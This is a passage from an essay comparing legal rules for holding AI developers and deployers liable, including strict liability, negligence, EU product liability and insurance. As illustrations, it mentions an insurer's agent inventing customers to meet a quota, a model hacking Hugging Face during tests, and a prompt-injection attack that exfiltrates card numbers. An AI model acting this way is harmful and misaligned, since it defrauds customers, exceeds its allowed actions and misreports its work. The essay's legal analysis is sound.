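Roman law put assets at stake more simply, by letting a master give a slave a separate fund, called a peculium, to trade with. People who did business with the slave could sue the master, but usually only up to the value of the fund. If the master had authorised the deal, he was liable for the full amount owed. A "digital peculium" would similarly set aside a fund to pay for harm an AI agent causes.

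Like an A-corp, such a fund would give victims something to claim against and cap the owner's losses. But the agent would not need to become a company, own anything or care about the money. The fund would belong to the deployer, which would have to refill it after each claim to keep using the agent. This would put the incentive on the party that chooses the model and writes the instructions. As with an A-corp, though, a fund of $100,000 would pay for small accidents but do nothing to deter a fraud worth $10 million.

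Argentina has come closest to trying something like an A-corp. On 29 May 2026 its government sent Congress a bill to allow companies run entirely by AI agents. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib approve of making such a company pay for harm its agents cause. But they object that the bill has no register of keys and does not require companies to disclose their owners, so a victim may be unable to find out which company's agents were responsible. The bill would require the company to put the word "Automatizada" in its name, which they call "a label, not a leash". The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that legal personhood would give AI a master key to the financial, economic and political system, and they reply that the danger lies in personhood without registration.

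The government backed down in August, a few days after a Senate committee resumed debating the bill, as Ybarra (2026) reports in *Senado*. Patricia Bullrich, the governing bloc's leader in the Senate, said that automated companies would need someone to answer for them, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026). The wording was still under discussion. Bullrich mentioned responsible human beings, but also at least one legal person with suitable expertise on the governing body, and a legal person can be another company. If the final law allowed that, the owners of an automated company could appoint a shell company with no assets to answer for it, and replace the shell whenever a court closed it.

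## Making developers and deployers answer for their agents

An AI agent's developer and deployer usually have more to lose than a shell company, and between them they choose the agent's training, instructions and tools. Legal scholars and campaigners have proposed several rules for holding these companies responsible. It helps to ask of each rule whether a company can avoid liability by replacing the agent, whether a person must have intended the harm, whether precautions reduce what the company owes, and who must prove what.

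### The law at the end of 2026

Air Canada tried the simplest excuse, that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own statements. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could book a flight at the normal price and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this, and it refused him the refund. In 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes, ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Moffatt received about C$812, including interest and fees.

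He did not have to show that anyone at Air Canada meant to mislead him, and the airline could not have escaped liability by switching the chatbot off. But the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and a wrong answer about a fare is much easier to foresee than a break-in. *Law at the Speed of AI* also cites *Mobley v Workday* (2024), in which a federal judge in California let a claim go ahead against a company that sells software for screening job applicants, on the basis that it had acted as the employers' agent. The supplier of an automated system can therefore be held responsible, as well as the company that uses it.

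California has since written the Air Canada principle into law. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the system caused the harm autonomously. Maggy Krell, the assemblywoman behind the law, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

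Barring the defence that an agent acted by itself is simple, but it doesn't create a new ground for suing. The victim still has to prove negligence or something else the law recognises, and the defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, the defendant can also blame other parties. An insurer whose agent invented customers could still argue that it could not have foreseen this, which is nearly the same as arguing that the agent did it by itself. *Law at the Speed of AI* replies that courts ask whether a company could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about, so an agent's unpredictability is part of the risk that its deployer accepted.

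Congress has not passed a liability law for AI. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in 2026, which Slabe describes as a bill for transparency reports, incident reports and independent audits. Such a law would have been useful after the attack on Hugging Face, because it is doubtful that any of the new state AI laws required OpenAI to report it. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would let people sue over AI systems as defective products. Both bills lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

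The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made it easier for victims to prove fault. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. That leaves the general rules on defective products, which the EU has rewritten to cover software.

### Treating the agent as an employee

Companies already answer for their employees' wrongdoing, but this does not help victims when no employee did anything wrong. In 2015 a robot at an American car-parts plant entered an area it should not have been in and crushed the head of a worker, Wanda Holbrook. Diamantis (2021), in *Algorithms Acting Badly*, recounts that her husband sued five robotics companies but could not claim that any of them had killed her. He had to look for an earlier careless act that indirectly led to her death. None of the companies had settled when Diamantis wrote.

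Diamantis would let a court treat an algorithm's conduct as the company's own act if the company has substantial control over the algorithm and seeks a substantial benefit from it. The test requires control because a company that controls an algorithm can make it safer, and benefit because it is fair for whoever profits to bear the losses. The insurer writes its agent's instructions and keeps the premiums, so a court could treat the invention of the nine customers as the insurer's own act, whichever instance of the agent invented them.

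Without such a rule, companies have a reason to automate too early. In *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2019), Diamantis predicts that they will prefer risking misconduct by algorithms, for which they often escape liability, to risking misconduct by employees. This is replacement on a larger scale, because the insurer would be replacing all its clerks with algorithms whose misconduct it often would not be liable for.

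Slabe objects that respondeat superior ignores a company's precautions. Diamantis agrees that the doctrine is a poor measure of a company's fault, and his 2021 proposal uses it only to attribute the agent's act to the company. A court would still have to find separately that the company was at fault, and its precautions could matter to that finding. Diamantis's *Employed Algorithms* (2022) is more open to the objection, because there he would hold the company liable "just as if the algorithm were a human employee".

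Slabe also points out that an AI system has no state of mind to attribute. Diamantis would infer the company's state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct, whether by people or algorithms. Slabe thinks prosecutors might struggle to prove a pattern, because investigating AI agents is complex and expensive. Diamantis concedes that his tests of control and benefit will be costly and unpredictable to apply. He still prefers them to fixed thresholds, because companies would divide up control and profits to stay just below any threshold.

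That defends the tests of control and benefit, but it doesn't show that a pattern is easy to prove. AI may make it easier, because investigators can put the same model in the same situation a hundred times, which they can't do with a clerk. But an insurer that changed models every few months might never use one long enough to establish a pattern, unless the court counted all the agents that had worked under the same quota. The court would have good reason to count them together, since the quota is what they have in common.

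Slabe's remaining objection is that prosecutors would still have to fit an agent's conduct to an existing crime, such as fraud or hacking. Diamantis sees using existing law as an advantage. Judges created respondeat superior and could extend it themselves, whereas a legislature would have to create a new offence.

Comparing agents to employees also brings in the limits of employment law. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), imagines an agent that goes online to buy party supplies and defrauds a stranger in an unrelated conversation. An employer is not normally liable for something so far from the employee's job. In another example, a user shows signs of being suicidal while talking to one of a developer's models. A week later a different model, which has no record of this, gives the user dangerous information. The second model was not careless, given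 the information it had, so a rule based on the model's own conduct might excuse the developer because one model had been swapped for another.

In *Beyond Respondeat Superior*, Brady would drop the comparison and treat AI as part of the company, because the company's data and incentives shape what it does. This is close to Bant's idea that a company's intentions lie in its systems. Brady's approach works best for AI that a company builds for its own use. When the insurer rents a model, it sets the quota, but someone else has shaped the model's dispositions.

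### Asking what a reasonable company would have done

A court can avoid many of these difficulties by judging the company's care instead of anyone's state of mind, an approach Ayres and Balkin (2024) defend in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They think courts consider a person's actual intentions partly to protect freedom, since people who fear punishment for honest mistakes may keep quiet when they have something useful to say. That reason doesn't apply to an AI program, which has no such freedom to protect.

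Their main principle is that using an AI agent in place of a person should not lower anyone's duty of care. If the insurer would have to check a clerk's sales, it must check an agent's sales too. A company whose human advisers owe clients the highest standard of care owes the same when an AI system gives the advice. Each company in the supply chain has duties that fit its role. A company that trains a model has to choose the data carefully and test the result. One that offers the model to the public may have to warn users, although a warning does not excuse a careless design.

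Victims struggle to prove carelessness when the company holds the records. Ramakrishnan, who also prefers negligence, would borrow a rule from product liability. If an agent does something that closely resembles a crime, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the company was careless. The company could still persuade the jury that it had been careful.

He would also extend negligence liability to more of the purely financial losses that courts are reluctant to compensate. In his example of the present rule, a famous stock trader's parrot escapes and seems to give investment tips, and people who lose money by following them cannot sue the trader. The same rule protects a careless developer whose agent defrauds a stranger, although the agent's conduct is far more like a crime than the parrot's.

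It is also hard to say how safe an agent must be. In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) proposes that an AI system is negligent if it causes injury more often than the combined rate for everyone doing the same task, human or AI. Suppose human clerks issue 4 false policies in every 10,000, AI agents issue 2, and each group issues half of all policies. The combined rate is 3, so an agent with a rate of 2.5 is not negligent. Once AI agents issue 90% of policies, the combined rate falls to 2.2, and the same agent is negligent even though its own rate hasn't changed.

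This gives companies a reason to keep improving, but Ramakrishnan finds two problems with such comparisons. If nearly everyone uses the same model, its own error rate becomes the standard, so the model will almost always meet it. A general-purpose agent may also do things for which there is no sensible comparison. For example, nobody knows how often a human assistant running every system in a house would cause a fire.

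### Making companies pay however careful they were

Strict liability avoids arguments about what was reasonable. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares developing the most advanced AI to blasting with dynamite, which can injure the neighbours even when done carefully. Developers would therefore pay for the harm their systems do, whatever precautions they took. They would still have a reason to be careful, because fewer accidents would mean fewer claims.

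The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, has a narrower proposal. Its model bill for American states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would apply only to developers of the most advanced models, and only to catastrophic harm. In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the institute argues that a single failure could do more damage than any victim, deployer or insurer could absorb. The bill would not cover nine false insurance policies, and it probably would not cover the attack on Hugging Face. Porcaro, in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, thinks the idea also makes sense for models that occasionally hack infrastructure or scam ordinary people.

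A disaster could also cost more than the developer is worth, which weakens the threat of having to pay. Weil proposes making up for this with extra damages in smaller cases. Suppose an accident caused by a flaw has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a $100 billion disaster and otherwise does $5 million of harm. A developer worth $10 billion could not pay the last $90 billion of the disaster, so a court could add one ten-thousandth of that, about $9 million, to the damages in each ordinary case. American courts usually reserve such punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so courts or legislatures would have to change the rules.

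The main objection to strict liability is that it deters useful work. Diamantis says in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI* that strict liability would "dampen innovation" and put American companies at a disadvantage abroad. Slabe adds that activities under strict liability, such as transporting nuclear waste, usually have a narrow purpose, so society loses little if companies do less of them, whereas AI has far more uses.

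How serious this is depends on who gets the benefits. Suppose a model brings $10 million of benefits a year and does $3 million of harm that no reasonable precaution would prevent. If the developer earns $6 million from the model, it can pay for the harm under strict liability and still profit, so it keeps the model available. If it gives the model away and earns only $2 million from related services, it withdraws the model, and society loses $7 million of net benefit. A negligence rule would keep the model available, but it can also do so when the harm exceeds the benefits. If the $2 million were the model's only benefit, a careful developer would still keep offering it and leave the victims with $3 million of losses.

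Ramakrishnan's most convincing examples against strict liability involve misuse. In one, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner uses the lessons to steal from someone's cryptocurrency account. It would be strange to make the developer pay for that theft just because the model taught well. A strict liability rule could avoid much of this problem by covering only harmful acts that an agent chose itself, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, and leaving misuse to negligence law.

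### Defective products in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale or into service after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for damage from a defective product even if it was careful. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Under article 7(2), which *Law at the Speed of AI* cites, courts must consider foreseeable uses and the product's ability to keep learning after release.

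Victims have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a victim may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. A manufacturer can usually defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

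Companies cannot claim under the directive, which covers injury and damage to private property or data but not purely financial loss. Hugging Face could not have used it, nor could customers whom the insurer billed for policies they never bought. The directive also applies mainly to manufacturers. A company that substantially modifies a product can count as its manufacturer, but one that only gives an agent an impossible quota probably does not.

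American product liability has a similar gap, because it does not normally cover a model that a company uses only internally, such as OpenAI's research model. American courts also tend to ask what a product's buyer would expect, which can work against people who did not buy it. Ramakrishnan cites a 1998 case in which someone turned fertiliser into a weapon. The court rejected a victim's claim because the fertiliser was as safe as a farmer would expect.

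### A crime of failing to prevent harm

Civil claims depend on victims who are willing to sue, so Slabe proposes a criminal offence. It is modelled on Britain's offence of failing to prevent fraud, but with no need to prove that anyone committed fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a certain threshold and that the company had developed and deployed it, including for internal use. The company would avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

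A trial over the attack on Hugging Face would be about OpenAI's decisions to continue the tests after the June alert and to restart them in July after two days of repairs. Nobody would have to show what OpenAI's staff intended. OpenAI has the records of those decisions, so it is reasonable to make the company prove that the decisions were sensible. Slabe notes that Congress has already made it a crime for a bank to wilfully fail to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering, and TD Bank pleaded guilty over such a failure in 2024. The offence Slabe proposes goes considerably further, because it would not require wilfulness.

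Slabe's wording would apply the offence only to a company that both developed and deployed the system. The insurer rents its agent, so it would escape liability even though it set the quota. Replacing "and" with "or" would cover the insurer, but it would also expose every small business that uses an agent, unless the threshold for harm were high. Like other rules that excuse companies for taking due care, the offence could also encourage procedures that merely look good in court. Slabe expects few convictions and hopes mainly to change how the industry behaves, so the offence's effect would depend heavily on how closely courts examined the safeguards.

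### Counting the agent's apparent intent as the company's

The most direct way to handle a crime that requires intent is for the court to ask whether the AI agent had it. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes this, along with treating whatever an AI system does as if the company deploying it had done it. OpenAI would then be guilty of hacking Hugging Face, although no one at the company wanted to.

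Attributing intent to an AI agent is less strange than it sounds. According to the law firm Jones Walker, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts have never needed to see inside a defendant's mind, since they infer intent from what people do and attribute it to companies, which have no minds. Ramakrishnan thinks an agent that pursues goals can have an intention in the sense the law needs, whether or not it is conscious.

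Intent would be fairly easy to judge in some cases. An agent that misreads a form and creates a customer by mistake has not intended fraud, but one that invents nine names on the last day of the month to reach its quota looks as if it has. Other cases would be much harder. While attacking real systems, Claude Mythos 5 concluded that it was in a simulation, so a court would have to decide whether it intended to attack real ones.

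A commenter on the post objected that someone whose dog bites a neighbour should pay the medical bills but should not be punished as if they had done the biting. The reply was that an AI agent is much more like an employee than a dog. That is true of what agents can do, but the objection about blame still stands, because a company that took every reasonable precaution would still be a criminal. Mukherjee and Chang more cautiously treat an agent's apparent pursuit of a goal as evidence about the people who built and used it, and its safety features as evidence of how much care those people took.

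The post's rule also fits rented agents badly. If the AI laboratory runs the model on its own servers and the insurer supplies only the quota, the laboratory might count as the deployer. A court would then convict the laboratory of a fraud that the insurer's quota had encouraged.

### How the rules compare

| Rule | Does swapping the agent help the company? | Must a person have intended the harm? | Do precautions reduce liability? | Who proves what? |
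|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent as employee | Possibly, if the court looks at one agent alone | No | Yes, if the court judges the company's fault separately | The victim or prosecutor proves control, benefit and fault |
| Reasonable care | Only if it was a careful response to a known risk | No | Yes | The victim proves carelessness |
| Strict liability | No | No | No, but they prevent accidents | The victim proves the harm and its cause |
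| EU product liability | No | No | Only if they make the product safe | The victim proves the defect, damage and link, sometimes with the help of presumptions |
| Failure to prevent harm | No | No | Yes, completely if they were reasonable | The prosecutor proves the harm and the company's role, and the company proves its precautions |
| Apparent intent | No | No | No | The victim or prosecutor proves what the agent did and seemed to intend |

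Liability rules also affect how much a company wants to know about its own agents. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, and concludes that regulators or independent experts must check their work in advance. Another commenter on the LessWrong post preferred strict liability to negligence because, under a negligence rule, a company that finds a danger and releases its model anyway has created evidence of its own carelessness. But strict liability can also discourage companies from keeping records, as with the brokers' recorded calls described earlier.

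### Dividing the loss between developer and deployer

Most of these rules could apply to the developer, the deployer or both. Economists generally want the loss to fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) applies this kind of reasoning and distinguishes people who choose to rely on an agent from outsiders. A deployer can bargain with the developer over its own losses, but a stranger harmed by the agent has no contract with either of them.

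Suppose 100 companies use the same agent, and at each company it has a 1% chance per year of doing $5 million of harm to outsiders. The expected harm is $50,000 a year per company, or $5 million a year in total. The developer can cut the chance to 0.2% at every company by spending $1 million a year on training and testing. Alternatively, each deployer can cut its own chance to 0.5% by spending $30,000 a year on checks.

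The developer's work costs $1 million and reduces the expected harm by $4 million, from $5 million to $1 million. A deployer's checks cost more than the $25,000 they save. The developer should therefore do the work, and it will if the law makes it pay for the harm, because the work cuts its yearly cost from $5 million to $2 million.

If the law made the deployers pay instead, the developer might still make its agent safer. The safer agent would save each deployer $40,000 a year in expected claims, and the developer needs only $10,000 from each to cover its costs. But this works only if deployers know the risk and have enough assets to pay the claims. A deployer with assets of $200,000 cannot lose more than that, so the safer agent is worth only $1,600 a year to it. A hundred such deployers would pay $160,000 in total, far too little to fund the work.

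Copying makes it pointless to punish one instance of an agent, but it also gives the developer an advantage, because repairing every copy is cheap. The developer's work costs the same however many companies use the agent, so it is worthwhile once there are more than 25 deployers.

The deployers should bear the loss instead if the danger comes mainly from how they use the agent. Suppose they give it impossible sales targets and full access to their customer databases. The developer's $1 million now cuts the chance only to 0.9%, which saves $500,000. Each deployer can spend $5,000 to restrict the agent's access, which cuts the chance to 0.1% and saves $45,000.

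| Who takes precautions | Total yearly cost in the first case | Total yearly cost in the second case |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $5 million | $5 million |
| Every deployer | $5.5 million ($2.5 million harm, $3 million precautions) | $1 million ($0.5 million harm, $0.5 million precautions) |
| The developer | $2 million ($1 million harm, $1 million precautions) | $5.5 million ($4.5 million harm, $1 million precautions) |

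Often both the developer and the deployer should take precautions. In the first case, suppose each deployer could also spend $2,000 to halve the risk that remained after the developer's work, which would save $5,000 per company. A court could make the developer liable in general but shift the loss to any deployer that had skipped the $2,000 check. A deployer that skipped it would then face an expected loss of $10,000 a year. California courts could do something similar because the state's new rule lets a developer point to the deployer's fault, although they would normally divide the loss between the two.

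Nobody has such exact figures for real agents, but a court can ask whether the same failure occurred at many deployers, which suggests a fault in the model, or only at those with a particular target or set of permissions.

### Agents from several companies

Dividing the loss is harder when several companies' agents work together. Anita Srinivasan, in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, describes systems in which one agent splits a request among specialist agents from other companies. Suppose the insurer's sales agent uses a second company's agent to confirm a customer's identity, and that agent uses a third company's agent to search public records. The third agent returns a near match, the second treats it as certain, and the first issues a policy to somebody who never asked for one.

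No person chose this combination, because the agents selected one another as they worked. Srinivasan points out that the law on component parts assumes a manufacturer that picked the parts in advance, and respondeat superior assumes a principal who authorised the work. California's rule stops all three companies from blaming the AI system's autonomy, but they can still blame one another. The victim may be unable to prove which agent caused the harm, because companies seldom record what their agents exchange.

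She would require a log of every handover, recording which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity, as the agents of an algorithmic corporation would. Legislators could then choose how to divide the loss. They could make each company liable for the whole amount, so that the victim can collect from any company with money, which can then recover the others' shares from them. They could make each company liable only for its own share, but then the victim loses out if one is bankrupt. Or they could presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it can show otherwise.

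The ease of replacing agents supports this kind of presumption. The coordinating agent can replace one specialist with another in seconds, so a penalty on the specialist's developer may change little if the coordinator keeps choosing the same sort of agent. But the presumption should fall on the insurer, not the coordinator's developer, if the insurer told its agent to use the cheapest identity check available.

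### Small deployers and insurance

Some deployers can neither prevent the harm their agents cause nor pay for it. *How Should AI Liability Work?* asks whether individuals and small businesses with little technical knowledge should bear risks they could not have foreseen. One such risk is prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text that an agent will read. Suppose a florist's agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and sends customers' card numbers to a thief. The florist cannot retrain the model and could not pay $5 million in damages. Suing her would compensate few of the customers and would hardly affect how the developer trains the next version.

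This is a strong case for making the developer liable. But exempting all small deployers would be a mistake, because a large company could then run its agents through a small subsidiary. A commenter on the LessWrong post predicted that even individuals would set up a company just to hold the liability for their AI system.

Compulsory insurance, which drivers already need in most places, would partly solve both problems. In the first case of the allocation example, insuring a deployer for $5 million would cost at least $50,000 a year with the ordinary agent and $10,000 with the safer one. That gives even a florist with few assets a reason to choose the safer agent, and it gives the developer a reason to build it. Insurance also ensures there is money for victims. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) treats quick relief for victims as an aim in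 its own right, alongside deterrence and market incentives, and recommends that policymakers combine all three.

This works only if insurers can tell a safer agent from a more dangerous one. That should be easier in one way than judging drivers, because an insurer can test one copy of an agent and learn something about all the others. But Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone can price the risk of a general-purpose model, since people may use it for almost anything. *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that if companies face strict liability and cannot practically manage or insure it, they may not use agents at all. Even a fair premium of $10,000 could be too much for a florist, which may mean that the agent is not worth its risks to her, or that most of its benefits go to other people.

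Identical copies also create a problem for insurers because they can all fail at once. Few drivers crash at the same time, so a car insurer can pay for their accidents from everyone's premiums. But if one flaw caused the same failure at all 100 companies, the claims would total $500 million, a hundred times the $5 million the insurer had collected in premiums that year. Insurers would have to hold large reserves or limit what they cover, and the developer, the government or the victims would bear any losses above the limit.
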